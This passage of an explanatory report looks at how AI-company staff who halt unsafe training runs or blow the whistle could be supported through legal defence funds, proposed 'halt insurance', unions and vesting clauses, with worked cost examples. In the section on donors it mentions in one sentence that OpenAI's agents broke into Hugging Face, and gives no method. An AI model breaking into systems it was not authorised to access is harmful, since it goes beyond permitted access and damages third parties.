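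The question about her own means could also cause trouble, because an engineer with $600,000 of vested shares looks rich on paper even if the company won't let her sell any this year. She would have to explain that on the form. Even if she meets every criterion, she has no right to a grant, because all three funds can reject any case and decide how much to give.

### The LASST fund

Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator with more than 15 years' experience, founded the New York nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) in 2024. Its AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund is the only one of the three that specialises in AI safety.

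The fund's terms, as listed on AIWI's *LASST* page, suit AI staff well. Contractors can apply, as can relatives and journalists who support a whistleblower. Insiders don't have to prove financial need, but their supporters do. The fund can pay for retaliation lawsuits, subpoena responses, court fees, advice before a disclosure, and technical experts whose work relates to the legal case. It can also pay for lawsuits that aim to change company behaviour more widely. LASST's own lawyers give free, privileged advice and help people find other lawyers.

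The fund covers only legal issues and expenses in the United States, so it wouldn't help a Google DeepMind researcher with an employment dispute in London. It doesn't pay for living costs, security, therapy, media advice or help with finding a new job. It also doesn't support anyone who obtained information illegally, so an engineer who broke into a restricted folder could lose both her funding and her protection under trade secret law.

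LASST prefers to pay after the insider has incurred an expense, though it can make exceptions. Ruth incurs the expense once her lawyer has done the work, so she doesn't necessarily have to pay the bill first. But many lawyers want a deposit before they start. If hers asked for $25,000, she would have to find the money herself or persuade LASST to pay early.

It is unclear whether the fund is still open. AIWI presents it as open but last changed its comparison of the three funds in November 2025. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* entry, last modified in April 2026, marks the fund as inactive and gives no reason. The directory is not always accurate. Its entry for AIWI's grants guide names Psst as the parent organisation, although AIWI publishes the guide and lists Psst as one of the funds in it.

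LASST's profile on a donation website, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, describes the group's campaigns and court briefs but doesn't mention the fund. The profile may predate the fund, since it describes the fight over OpenAI's restructuring as still under way, but the fund could also have closed.

The newest evidence therefore suggests that the fund is closed, but it comes from a directory that is not very reliable. An insider should ask LASST directly and not count on the grant until LASST confirms it. Even if the grants have stopped, LASST's lawyers may be able to advise her.

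### Grants from Psst and The Signals Network

The other two funds cover a wider range of costs and can help people outside the United States.

| | LASST | Psst | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside lawyers | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Court costs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Living costs | No | During proceedings | Yes, but not long term |
| Security and therapy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Insider's finances | No proof of need | Case by case | Case by case |
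| Costs not yet incurred | Possible | Possible | Preferred |

An insider can receive grants from more than one fund. The Signals Network prefers to pay upcoming costs, so it is a better source for next month's rent, while LASST could pay the lawyer's invoices as they arrive. Psst's limit on outside lawyers matters more for a long lawsuit than for early advice, which its own staff can give. AIWI's profile of Psst lists no expense that Psst cannot cover, but Psst chooses which cases it takes.

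The Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, asks clients whose retaliation cases reach active litigation to contribute to the costs according to their means. Clients typically get this money back if they win or settle. Those who lose do not, even though they have the greatest need for help with the costs.

### How much money there is

AIWI gives no grant amounts for any of the three funds, and the public figures describe whole organisations or programmes.

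Lucido's *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology*, a summary of LASST's 2024 tax filing, shows revenue of $756,000 and assets of $668,000. It lists expenses as zero, which can't be right because it also lists a $30,000 salary. If LASST started the year with nothing, the gap between revenue and assets implies that it spent at least $88,000. LASST also has to pay for campaigns and court briefs, but even if it had put all its assets into the defence fund, they would have covered only four legal bills of $150,000.

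Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is one of LASST's donors. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)* records $150,000 from him in 2025, including $50,000 from a pledge to match other donations. That is enough for one case of this size, if LASST spent it on nothing else.

The Signals Network's grants are probably much smaller. AIWI says dozens of people benefit from its fund every year. If only 24 people shared the whole $105,000 programme budget, they would receive less than $4,400 each on average. Few of them would work in AI. The Signals Network's *2025 in focus* reports that 11% of that year's cases, or about nine people, came from technology and AI.

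Psst relies on donations and grants, according to its appeal for support, *We need you*. Other whistleblower funds also seem modest. *DEFIANCE.org Defends Whistleblowers Against Trump* commits "tens of thousands of dollars" to grants for US government workers, which would not pay for one long retaliation case.

A fund has some reason to keep its finances private. If Ruth's employer knew that her grant would run out at $50,000, it could drag out the case until she had spent it. But a fund could publish the number of grants it made last year and the median amount without revealing anything about a particular case. Ruth would then know whether she could reasonably hope for $5,000 or $100,000.

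Without those figures, she has to decide whether to risk her job before she knows what help she will get. If she guesses that she has a 50% chance of a $150,000 grant, it is worth $75,000 on average, but she will receive either the full grant or nothing, and her family has to be able to cope with nothing. It would be much safer to get a written commitment before she reports. She can ask for one because all three funds can pay for future costs. She can also ask how large the fund's biggest grant has been.

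### What the grants would leave uncovered

Omar, a hypothetical senior colleague of Ruth's, warns a regulator about the training run and loses his job. His legal bill is $150,000, he goes a year without his $300,000 salary, and he forfeits $2 million in unvested equity. Kokotajlo put about as much equity at risk, although his had already vested.

In the better case, LASST's fund is open and pays the whole legal bill, and The Signals Network gives the insider $10,000 for living costs. In the worse case, LASST's fund is closed and he receives only the $10,000. Both grants are hypothetical, and $10,000 would be generous given The Signals Network's budget.

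| Loss | Amount | Covered, better case | Covered, worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal bill | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| Salary | $300,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Equity | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $2,450,000 | $160,000 (6.5%) | $10,000 (0.4%) |

The 6.5% understates how useful the legal grant could be. Omar needs cash to keep his case going, and winning might recover some of his salary and equity. If the $150,000 gives him a 40% chance of winning $1 million, it is worth $400,000 to him on average. But a contingency lawyer might take a case with those odds, so the grant matters more to someone whose claim is too small or uncertain to attract one, such as a contractor who lost $60,000 in pay, or to an engineer who needs to respond to a subpoena and has no claim for money.

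### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Some people who fund this support have made money from AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Suppose a donor holds $50 million of Anthropic shares and gives $150,000 to a defence fund. If an Anthropic engineer uses the fund to make a disclosure that lowers the share price by 2%, the donor loses $1 million. The donor might give less the following year, and a fund that depends on the donor might hesitate to take the case.

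Several steps separate the donor from the case. Tallinn gives through a process in which other people evaluate the applicants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve people took part in the 2025 round. The rules on third-party payment also require the lawyer to keep the case confidential, so a donor would normally learn about a disclosure only when everyone else did.

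LASST has also publicly opposed AI companies. It helped organise a coalition against OpenAI's restructuring, and it discovered from corporate filings that xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation. This is reassuring for staff at those companies, but it is weaker evidence of how LASST would treat a complaint against Anthropic, in which its donor invested.

Direct interference seems less likely to me than a shortage of money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood has a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth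 to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings.

If AI shares fell sharply, donors would have less to give at a time when more insiders might need help, because companies would be cutting staff and perhaps safety work. A fund could protect itself by holding enough cash, rather than AI shares, to cover several years of spending. It could also publish its donors' names so that applicants could check whether any of them had a stake in their employer. Refusing all money from the AI industry would reduce these risks further, but LASST might then have had no fund to offer.

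### Larger and guaranteed funds

If Berger's forecast of $40 billion a year is right, donors could easily afford a much larger fund, although nobody has promised any of that money to whistleblowers. One thousandth of it, $40 million a year, would pay 266 legal bills of $150,000 but fully compensate only 16 people with losses like Omar's. Donors could therefore promise to pay nearly every reasonable legal bill at a modest cost, but lost equity is expensive enough to need a different arrangement, such as insurance.

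Crowdfunding is another possibility. The *Seen WithMe* proposal on Manifund, a website where people seek money for projects, includes $22,000 to build a platform where the public could help pay for lawsuits and whistleblowers' living costs. A related proposal, *WithMe test case 001*, estimates that one AI whistleblower's case would cost between $3 million and $8 million. That is at least 20 times Omar's bill, though it is one plaintiff's estimate for their own case. The plan was to raise enough to file the lawsuit publicly, then rely on public interest to bring in the rest.

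A public fundraising campaign could leave a plaintiff with a half-funded lawsuit against a company that can afford to wait. It would also show the company exactly how much money the plaintiff had left, and it wouldn't work for someone who wanted to stay anonymous.

Lawmakers could instead make developers pay. If five large developers had to support a fund that paid up to $150,000 to each of 50 insiders a year, the fund would need up to $7.5 million a year plus running costs. Each company would owe about $1.5 million, which is less than Omar alone loses in equity. With a compulsory levy, support for insiders wouldn't depend on donors' enthusiasm, and the law could entitle insiders to payment if they met certain conditions.

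Someone would have to judge whether each applicant had a genuine safety concern. If the fund paid everyone who applied, people might present ordinary grievances as safety concerns, but examining every case closely would leave insiders waiting for a committee. A reasonable compromise would be to pay the first $20,000 as soon as an independent lawyer certified that the concern was genuine, and review the case before paying more.

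The developers would also have to be kept from controlling the money. The AI Safety Fund, which supports research, shows how control can shift. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped pay for it, along with philanthropists including Tallinn, and the independent Meridian Institute managed it at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, which those four companies had founded, then took over the management, as its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* explains. This may do little harm for research grants, but in a whistleblower fund it could give an employer influence over the money its own staff needed to sue it.

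A state could also pay insiders out of fines, but one maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53 would cover only six legal bills of $150,000. The state would also have no fine money to pay out until it had won its first case. Sayidali and colleagues describe an amendment in Congress to the annual defence bill that would extend protection to contractors and give insiders remedies for retaliation. Those remedies could be valuable to Omar at the end of a lawsuit, but he would need money to get that far.

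### Public schemes in Europe and the United States

Article 20 of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to offer whistleblowers free, independent information and advice, as well as legal aid in criminal and cross-border civil cases. Financial assistance and psychological support during legal proceedings are optional.

If an Irish subsidiary fires a well-paid AI engineer in Dublin, the dispute is normally a domestic civil case, so the directive leaves it to Ireland to decide whether to provide legal aid. Countries can also restrict legal aid to people with low incomes. The engineer would get good free advice but might have to pay for everything else.

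Since 2022, French judges have been able to order an employer to advance a whistleblower's legal costs during a retaliation case. They can also order it to advance living costs if the report has seriously damaged the whistleblower's finances, and can let the whistleblower keep the money whatever the outcome. Because the employer pays before the case ends, this solves the timing problem without a fund, though the whistleblower still needs a lawyer to ask for the money.

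The SEC pays far larger sums, but as rewards for information. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that the information must lead to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.25 million each, which would cover roughly half of Omar's loss.

Omar would be unwise to rely on an SEC whistleblower award. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* shows that awards fell from $600 million in 2023 to $255 million in 2024, and then to $60 million. Outten & Golden's *Whistleblower Blog* reports that the SEC's award fund still held nearly $319 million at the end of the 2025 fiscal year. The SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, more than 560 for each person who received an award, although most awards are for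 tips from earlier years. If Omar's company had not broken securities law, he would get nothing, however much he had lost.

### Whether grants deter retaliation

A discretionary grant is unlikely to stop an employer from retaliating, because the company usually doesn't know whether the insider has one. The insider may not know either when the company decides to fire her, and a grant that arrives afterwards can only reduce the harm to her.

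A guaranteed fund would have more effect, because employers would know that almost anyone they fired could afford to sue. Suppose a company expects one in ten fired insiders to sue, and each suit costs it $1 million. Each dismissal then costs it $100,000 on average. If a guaranteed fund raised the share to eight in ten, the average would rise to $800,000. This might deter a small company, but a frontier developer might lose more than that if Ruth delayed a large training run by a week.

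The other consequences of a lawsuit probably deter such a company more. A court could reinstate Ruth, make her managers testify under oath and force the company to hand over its internal messages about the unfinished test. None of this can happen if she runs out of money first, so even a discretionary grant can make the threat of a lawsuit more credible once her employer learns of the grant.

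## Insurance against the personal cost of a safety halt

Insurance works best for losses that are rare but too large for one person to bear, such as losing unvested equity in an AI company. Halt insurance would be any arrangement, agreed in advance, that pays an insider for losses caused by a safety halt. Unlike someone relying on a discretionary grant, an insured insider would know before refusing to proceed how much they would receive if the company fired them. No insurer or donor appears to offer halt insurance to AI staff. The nearest existing product covers Canadian engineers, and most of the proposals for AI staff are forum posts.

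### What people have proposed

A reader suggested "whistle-blower insurance" in a comment on Schneier's computer security blog post *The Importance of Protecting Cybersecurity Whistleblowers* (2019). It would resemble unemployment insurance but pay full wages to people dismissed for whistleblowing.

Proposals to compensate AI staff followed Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. On LessWrong, simeon_c asked whether AI safety funders could repay part of the equity Kokotajlo was giving up, which would also encourage others to refuse. Another user thought a lawsuit against OpenAI might be a better use of the money, because a court ruling would help every former employee, including those who had never heard of the fund, and wouldn't reward OpenAI for behaving badly. That was a good argument about OpenAI's exit terms, which were legally weak. It is less useful for someone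 who loses unvested shares under an ordinary vesting rule, because a court would have no unlawful term to strike down.

*AI and integrity*, a post on the EA Forum, proposes that donors cover half of a whistleblower's losses. Omar, Ruth's senior colleague, would receive about $1.2 million of his $2.45 million loss. The post guesses that some foundations would pay $1 million to $10 million to place a person of integrity inside OpenAI, so a credible account from someone who has left would be good value. The whistleblower would still lose half, which would be evidence of sincerity. The post also suggests a yearly integrity prize of about $100,000, but nobody could count on winning it when deciding whether to halt a training run.

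*Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity*, a 2024 LessWrong post, proposes that companies give cash instead of equity to the people who judge whether a model is safe. This would reduce a loss that insurance against dismissal would not cover. Ruth's 4,800 shares, half of them vested, are worth $1.2 million. If her halt delays a product and the share price falls by 5%, she loses $60,000 even if nobody retaliates.

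One commenter estimated that replacing the equity of 1,000 staff with cash would cost a company an extra $600 million a year. Another pointed out that only a small fraction of those staff evaluate risks. At the same rate per person, covering 50 people would cost $30 million a year, which a frontier developer could afford.

In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for lawmakers, Ganz and Koch (2026) want the law to list lost equity among the losses for which courts can compensate whistleblowers. They think courts would probably award it already, whereas Gitau and colleagues consider the law unsettled. An explicit rule would help either way, but Ruth would still have to win a lawsuit before receiving any money.

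None of these proposals specifies a premium or how anyone would settle a claim.

### The policy that covers Canadian engineers

Engineers and geoscientists in 13 Canadian professional associations already have whistleblower insurance through a group policy. XL Specialty Insurance Company's *Master Policy Secondary Professional Liability Insurance* (2024) pays up to $75,000 for income lost after a dismissal, $75,000 for legal advice and $10,000 for help finding a new job, presumably in Canadian dollars. A separate policy for Ontario engineers, described in BMS's *OSPE Secondary Professional Liability Insurance (PLI)*, pays up to $25,000.

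Engineers Canada's *An Overview of Secondary Professional Liability Insurance* says the group policy is for people who report "illegal or unsafe practices", so the practice need not break the law. In *Whistleblower coverage*, Belton, the broker's vice president, explains that an engineer must be acting on an obligation in their association's code of ethics or bylaws. AI researchers generally have no licensing body, so an insurer would need some other standard. The company's published safety framework is the obvious substitute, but the company would then set the standard for its own staff's claims.

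The wording would also leave large gaps in Ruth's protection. It covers reporting misconduct, so she could claim for her memo but probably not for refusing to approve the run. It covers lost income only after a dismissal, not a demotion.

The policy protects against fewer kinds of lawsuit than Belton's description suggests. Belton says it covers the defence and damages if a firm sues an engineer for whistleblowing, but the policy lists the claims it covers, such as libel and invasion of privacy, and excludes liability that exists only because of a contract. An AI company would be more likely to sue over trade secrets or a confidentiality agreement, so Ruth would probably have to pay for that defence herself.

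The policy is very cheap, however. XL Specialty Insurance Company's *Declarations* (2025) lists the premium as $729,394 for the year to March 2026, and that includes cover for ordinary professional negligence. If the associations had 100,000 members between them, it would cost about $7 each. Members are enrolled automatically, according to Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Secondary Professional Liability Insurance Program (SPLIP) Questions & Answers* (2024).

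The low limits help keep the price down. Even if Omar could claim all three maximum payments, he would receive 160,000 Canadian dollars towards a loss of 2.45 million US dollars. Without claims figures, it is also hard to know whether engineers rarely lose their jobs for reporting or rarely use the cover.

Employers can already insure their side of the dispute by buying employment practices liability policies. According to IRMI's insurance glossary entry *whistleblower claim*, these policies cover such claims. Ruth's company may therefore be insured against her lawsuit while she has no insurance against losing her job.

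### Writing a policy for Ruth

A hypothetical policy for Ruth would first have to define a halt. It could require the kind of memo her lawyer would want. It should pay even if her manager overrules her and starts the run, because she has taken the same risk with her job.

Resignation is harder to insure because the policyholder controls it. If the policy paid for resignations like Jacob Coxon's, anyone who was planning to leave would have a reason to buy it. The policy could still cover an engineer who resigned because the company had taken away her responsibilities after a halt.

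**Good faith.** The insurer should ask whether Ruth's concern was reasonable when she raised it. Even if the finished test later shows that the model is safe, she may have been right to wait for the result. The insurer could apply Ganz and Koch's legal standard, which is whether someone with similar expertise would have believed the same thing in the same circumstances. Ganz and Koch would also protect people regardless of motive, so the insurer wouldn't have to decide whether Ruth dislikes her manager.

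A commenter on *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity* suggested paying evaluators nothing until someone proved them right, then giving them a huge prize. Another replied that this could exclude competent people who had no other income. The scheme would also be unfair to an evaluator whose halt prevented a disaster, since she might never be able to prove that the disaster would have happened.

A panel of independent AI experts could judge the claim, but the federal trade secret immunity probably wouldn't cover what Ruth told them, since an insurer is neither a lawyer nor an official. For a full review, the company would have to agree in advance to let the panel see its documents, which is more realistic if the company helped set up the insurance.

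The company may say it fired Ruth for poor performance rather than because of the halt. If the insurer waits for a court to decide, she could go years without the money. The policy could instead presume that a documented halt caused any dismissal within the following year, unless the company showed that she had committed serious misconduct.

This would sometimes pay people who would have lost their jobs anyway, but the extra cost may be small. Suppose a halt carries a 30% chance of a retaliatory dismissal, and ordinary layoffs independently affect 5% of staff a year. Covering layoffs as well would raise the chance of a payout from 30% to only 33.5%. The greater danger is that someone who expects a bad review will invent a safety concern, so the panel would still need to look at the halt itself.

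**Value.** Ruth's unvested shares are worth $600,000 at $250 each, but the price could double or collapse before they would have vested. The share sales that companies arrange for staff provide a price, but they may be months apart. The simplest solution is for Ruth and the insurer to agree a value each year, as people do when they insure a painting. The insurer could pay in instalments on the original vesting dates and deduct part of the value of any equity she received from a new employer.

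The payout should never exceed the loss. If Ruth earned $300,000 a year and had $600,000 in unvested shares, being fired and spending a year out of work would cost her $900,000. A $2 million payout would leave her $1.1 million better off than if she had kept her job. A policy that covered 80% of her loss would pay her $720,000, and she would bear the other $180,000.

### The premium and who buys the cover

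The basic price of a policy is:

premium = h × q × C × (1 + m)

Here h is the yearly chance that the policyholder carries out a halt, and q is the chance that she then suffers the insured loss. C is the payout, and m is the insurer's margin for running costs, profit and uncertainty.

For a senior researcher with as much at stake as Omar, invented values of 1% for h, 30% for q and $2 million for C give an average payout of $6,000 a year. Adding a 30% margin makes the premium $7,800. That is about 1.4% of the median pay that Anthropic engineers report, so most of them could afford it.

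This price depends on people buying the cover even if they are unlikely to use it. Suppose 1,000 researchers work at frontier companies. Fifty of them each have a 20% chance of halting something this year, and the other 950 never would. On average, there would be ten halts.

| Who buys | Average h | Premium per person | Total premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 researchers | 1% | $7,800 | $7.8 million |
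| Only the 50 who may halt | 20% | $156,000 | $7.8 million |

The 950 have little reason to pay $7,800 for something they will never need. If they drop out, the insurer still expects ten halts but has only 50 people to share the cost, so the price rises to $156,000 each. This is adverse selection, in which the people most likely to claim are also the most likely to buy. Some of the 50 would find the new price too high and leave as well. If those who stayed were even more likely to halt, the price would rise again.

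Automatic enrolment solves this for the Canadian engineers. Insurers can also impose a waiting period, as German legal-expenses policies commonly do for employment disputes, or exclude problems the buyer already knows about. Either rule would stop Ruth from buying a policy on Saturday to cover Monday's refusal. Ideally, AI staff would be covered from their first day, before they know whether they will have anything to object to.

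The insurer would also have to guess q. The 37% dismissal rate in the False Claims Act sample is a poor guide because those disputes had already reached court. If q were 60%, the premium would double to $15,600. With no record of claims from AI staff, a cautious insurer would probably charge a margin well above 30%.

Another difficulty is that several people may halt the same run. If 20 researchers refused together and the company fired them all, the insurer would owe $40 million at once, more than five years of premiums from all 1,000 researchers. XL's policy caps payouts at $500,000 per project and $20 million a year. Similar caps would make halt insurance easier to sell, but each person would receive less money when more experts agreed that something was wrong. A donor or a larger insurer would have to cover joint halts.

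### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to behave differently when someone else will bear the cost. If Ruth were insured, she might be more willing to refuse to approve a run. The insurance is partly meant to have this effect, and research on unemployment insurance suggests that people report problems at work more often when losing a job costs them less. But if cover doubled the chance of a halt, the premium would double too.

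A commercial insurer would lose money on a halt whether or not the halt was justified. It might raise Ruth's premium after her first refusal, or decline to cover teams working on the most dangerous systems. A donor who cared about safety would be glad to pay for some of these halts, which is a good reason not to leave the whole arrangement to a commercial insurer.

Managers might also fire people more readily if they knew that insurance would pay those they fired. US states deal with a similar problem in unemployment insurance by charging higher taxes to employers whose former staff claim more benefits. A compulsory scheme for AI developers could likewise charge more to companies that dismiss many people after safety halts.

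### Who could provide it

There are several possible providers, and each would leave someone different with the bill.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial policy | The insider, perhaps with help from the employer | A contractual right to payment | High price if only likely claimants buy |
| Mutual pool | Participating staff | Members understand the work | One joint halt could empty it |
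| Donor guarantee | Philanthropists | Free to staff | Depends on the donor having cash ready |
| Vesting clause | The developer | Replaces the lost shares directly | The developer has to agree to it |

Similar commercial insurance exists for lawyers' bills. In Britain, legal-expenses insurers usually fund a case only if it is more likely than not to succeed, which could rule out a novel claim about a lawful training run. US government employees can buy liability insurance that pays for a lawyer if someone accuses them of misconduct at work. Federal agencies must reimburse managers, supervisors and law enforcement officers for up to half the premium.

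Congress could likewise require AI developers to pay half of the $7,800 annual premium for staff who approve training runs. That would be $3,900 a year, a trivial sum for the company, and the employee would choose the insurer. But neither kind of existing policy replaces lost pay or shares, so someone would have to design that coverage from scratch.

AI employees could insure each other through a mutual pool, though nobody appears to have proposed a full mutual insurer for them. Its members would know more about training runs than an ordinary insurer, and it wouldn't need to make a profit. But it would suffer from the same adverse selection, and a company could learn from a leaked membership list which staff expected trouble. If the pool promised fixed payouts, it might also need an insurance licence.

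Strike funds are the closest working model. Everyone in the union pays dues, including members who would vote against a strike, which reduces adverse selection. Members decide together when to stop work, which makes it hard for one person to invent a claim.

The payments are small, though. The United Auto Workers paid strikers $500 a week in 2023. Fortune (2022) reports that the Solidarity Fund, which supports individual tech workers and was co-created by a former Google employee, had given $140,000 to 56 people, or $2,500 each. Another fund, for Apple and Netflix workers, had given $45,000 to nine people, or $5,000 each. Payments of this size could pay a contractor's rent but would cover very little of Omar's losses.

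A union could instead negotiate over the shares themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What if AI safety employees unionised* mentions contracts that let shares continue vesting during a strike. The post is sceptical that a union would work for US AI staff because American employers don't have to negotiate over business strategy, supervisors can't join, and companies can permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions. The commenter replied that leading a team doesn't automatically make someone a supervisor, so more researchers may be eligible than the post implies.

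Google DeepMind staff in Britain have tried to form a union over military contracts. They want an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, and their campaign includes "research strikes" in which staff would stop work on core products (Fortune, 2026). A right to refuse, if the company respected it, would have helped Ruth more than money after a dismissal.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which researchers would stop capability work for a set number of months once enough colleagues at every frontier company had signed. It identifies lost income as an obstacle but doesn't propose replacing it. Paying 500 researchers for three months at Anthropic's median pay would cost about $70 million, which a large donor could afford but a small employee pool could not.

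A donor who offered a **guarantee** to the 1,000 researchers in the example would expect to pay about $6 million a year, or $3 million under the 50% match in *AI and integrity*. The cover would be free to researchers, so none would drop out to save money. They would also know about it in advance, whereas an insider who hopes for a reward afterwards may wait for a promise before acting.

Like a defence fund, the guarantee would be safer if the donor backed it with cash rather than AI shares. It also carries a legal risk, because the company could accuse the donor of encouraging staff to break their contracts. The donor could weaken that accusation by limiting the guarantee to reasonable safety concerns and letting independent trustees decide claims, but would still need good lawyers.

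The developer could add a clause to its employment contracts promising that if it dismissed someone within two years of a good-faith halt, her unvested shares would continue to vest on the original dates. This clause is hypothetical, but some technology companies already use a similar one that speeds up vesting if another company buys the employer and then dismisses the employee.

Because Ruth would receive the shares themselves, nobody would have to estimate their value. The company would also bear the cost of firing her, so it would have a reason to keep her. The clause would need an independent arbitrator, because otherwise the company could declare her concern unreasonable. It should also allow her to report dangers to the authorities without losing the shares.

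Unlike cash insurance, the clause doesn't protect against a fall in the share price. If the halt exposed a problem serious enough to halve the price, Ruth would keep her shares but lose half their value. Paying risk evaluators in cash would reduce that loss, so it works well alongside the clause.

US mining law offers a precedent for making employers pay workers idled by a safety halt. Under 30 U.S.C. 821, when a federal safety order closes a mine, the operator must pay the idled miners for the rest of their shift. If the closure continues, miners on the next shift get up to four hours' pay. The operator owes these payments even if a later review overturns the order. If the operator had violated a safety standard, miners can receive up to a week's pay once the order is final.

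The mining rule avoids most of the disputes an insurer would face, because a government inspector decides when to close the mine and the payroll shows what each miner has lost. The rule also gives miners less reason to resent a colleague who called the inspector. But the sums are small, and the rule doesn't compensate someone who loses her job. AI developers also don't face inspectors with the same routine power to stop a training run. A developer could still copy the useful part of the rule by guaranteeing that a halt won't reduce anyone's pay, bonus or vesting, so Ruth's colleagues wouldn't lose money because of her caution.

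### Objections to halt insurance

Insurance could encourage people to stop work for no good reason, but some needless halts would be worth accepting. If each needless halt cost a company $5 million in delay, and a necessary one prevented $1 billion in damage (the threshold in SB 53), 200 needless halts would cost as much as one necessary halt saved. If a delay cost $50 million, the number would fall to 20, so the case for accepting needless halts depends heavily on how long they last. A company could limit the cost by having a senior safety committee review each halt within a few days.

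The debate over cash pay raised a subtler version of this worry. One commenter described the argument that a warning is more convincing when it costs the person who gives it a lot of money. Another replied that a company should act on the estimated risk, regardless of the evaluator's personal sacrifice. The first commenter agreed in principle but didn't expect companies to manage risk that well. Insurance that covers 80% of the loss is a reasonable compromise, since Ruth would still risk $180,000.

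Insurance could also make it cheaper for a company's most careful staff to leave, which is a strong objection to any scheme that pays for resignations. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* points out that people who resign lose their bargaining power with the company. If donors had paid Coxon for his lost shares, they might have encouraged other cautious researchers to leave, and their replacements might have been less willing to object. The best answer is to cover halts and the retaliation that follows, but not ordinary resignations, because this gives engineers more reason to stay and refuse.

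Finally, a donor or insurer might pay what the employer ought to pay. Insurers normally deal with this through subrogation, which means taking over the policyholder's legal claim after paying her. The insurer would pay Ruth straight away, then sue the company to recover the money. It could wait years for a verdict, so the company couldn't win by exhausting her savings. But the insurer would have only Ruth's rights against the company. If the training run was lawful and the law didn't protect her refusal, the insurer might recover nothing, whereas a vesting clause would still require the company to pay.

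## Evidence on whether lower costs lead more people to report

Donors who pay an insider's legal bill or guarantee her lost shares usually also hope that other insiders will see that objecting now costs less, and will object too. Research on unemployment benefits and fraud rewards mostly supports that hope, but the workers studied had much less to lose than Ruth or Omar.

### Unemployment benefits

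Higher unemployment benefits reduce the financial harm to a worker who loses her job for complaining about a dangerous machine. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested whether large increases in US unemployment benefits affected reporting. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which also found more violations and imposed more penalties. The extra benefit wasn't a reward for complaining, since only people who lost their jobs could collect it.

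The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation seemed more likely because they had poor employee relations, weak internal controls and weak monitoring. This supports the explanation that workers had become less afraid of dismissal. But states may raise benefits in hard times, when badly run firms might also cut corners on safety, which could increase both complaints and violations.

Evidence on sexual harassment complaints makes a recession a less likely explanation. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2022) examined charges that workers filed with the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. They couldn't count the victims who kept quiet, so they measured the share of charges that the agency judged to have merit. If victims become more afraid of losing their jobs, they should bring only their strongest cases, and that share should rise.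 It rose by 0.5 to 0.7% for each percentage point increase in unemployment. Higher unemployment therefore seems to make workers more reluctant to complain, so a recession alone should have reduced the number of safety complaints.

They found a much bigger effect when North Carolina halved its unemployment benefits after the Great Recession. The share of charges with merit rose by more than 30%. That was a rise of 7 percentage points compared with nearby southern states that didn't change their benefits, according to a summary by the research organisation Equitable Growth.

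Those figures imply that the share rose from about 23% to 30%. If the number of strong charges stayed the same, total charges must have fallen by about 23%, with the entire drop among weaker charges. The drop would be larger if some victims with strong cases also kept quiet. This is one state's experience, though, and the share could also have risen because harassment became more serious.

### Rewards for exposing fraud

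In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who exposed 216 cases of fraud between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with at least $750 million in assets. In a 2007 version of the paper, they credited employees with revealing 19% of the frauds, auditors with 14% and the SEC with 6%. People were significantly more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or could earn a reward.

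The evidence on rewards comes from frauds against the government, for which the False Claims Act pays whistleblowers. Companies that sell to the government may differ from others in ways that also make fraud easier to find. The sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, so it can't show how many employees knew about a fraud and said nothing.

Without a reward, an employee had little to gain. *Whistleblowing*, a research review by Bigus and Momsen (2023), reports that journalists who broke a fraud story went on to better jobs than comparable colleagues. The consequences for employees were so severe that Dyck and his co-authors were surprised any of them talked. In a British study by Kenny and Fotaki, 63% of 92 whistleblowers were dismissed and another 28% resigned. Those who lost their jobs were unemployed for an average of 3.5 years, about three times as long as Dey and colleagues found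 in the United States. The people Kenny and Fotaki interviewed may have had worse experiences than most, but their legal costs of £1,000 to £100,000 are similar in scale to AIWI's estimate.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's current reward programme. According to Bigus and Momsen, Berger and Lee estimate that the law reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 12 to 22%. The law also protected whistleblowers against retaliation, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. It also measures fraud rather than the number of people who came forward.

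Collier's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research in which Zheng concludes that very large rewards can reduce whistleblowing because employees stop receiving the information they would need to report a problem. An AI company could easily withhold such information by leaving safety staff out of meetings, as Joshua Achiam predicted when he criticised the right-to-warn letter. Support that only covers an insider's losses gives managers less reason to exclude her than a multimillion-dollar reward would.

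### Equity and silence

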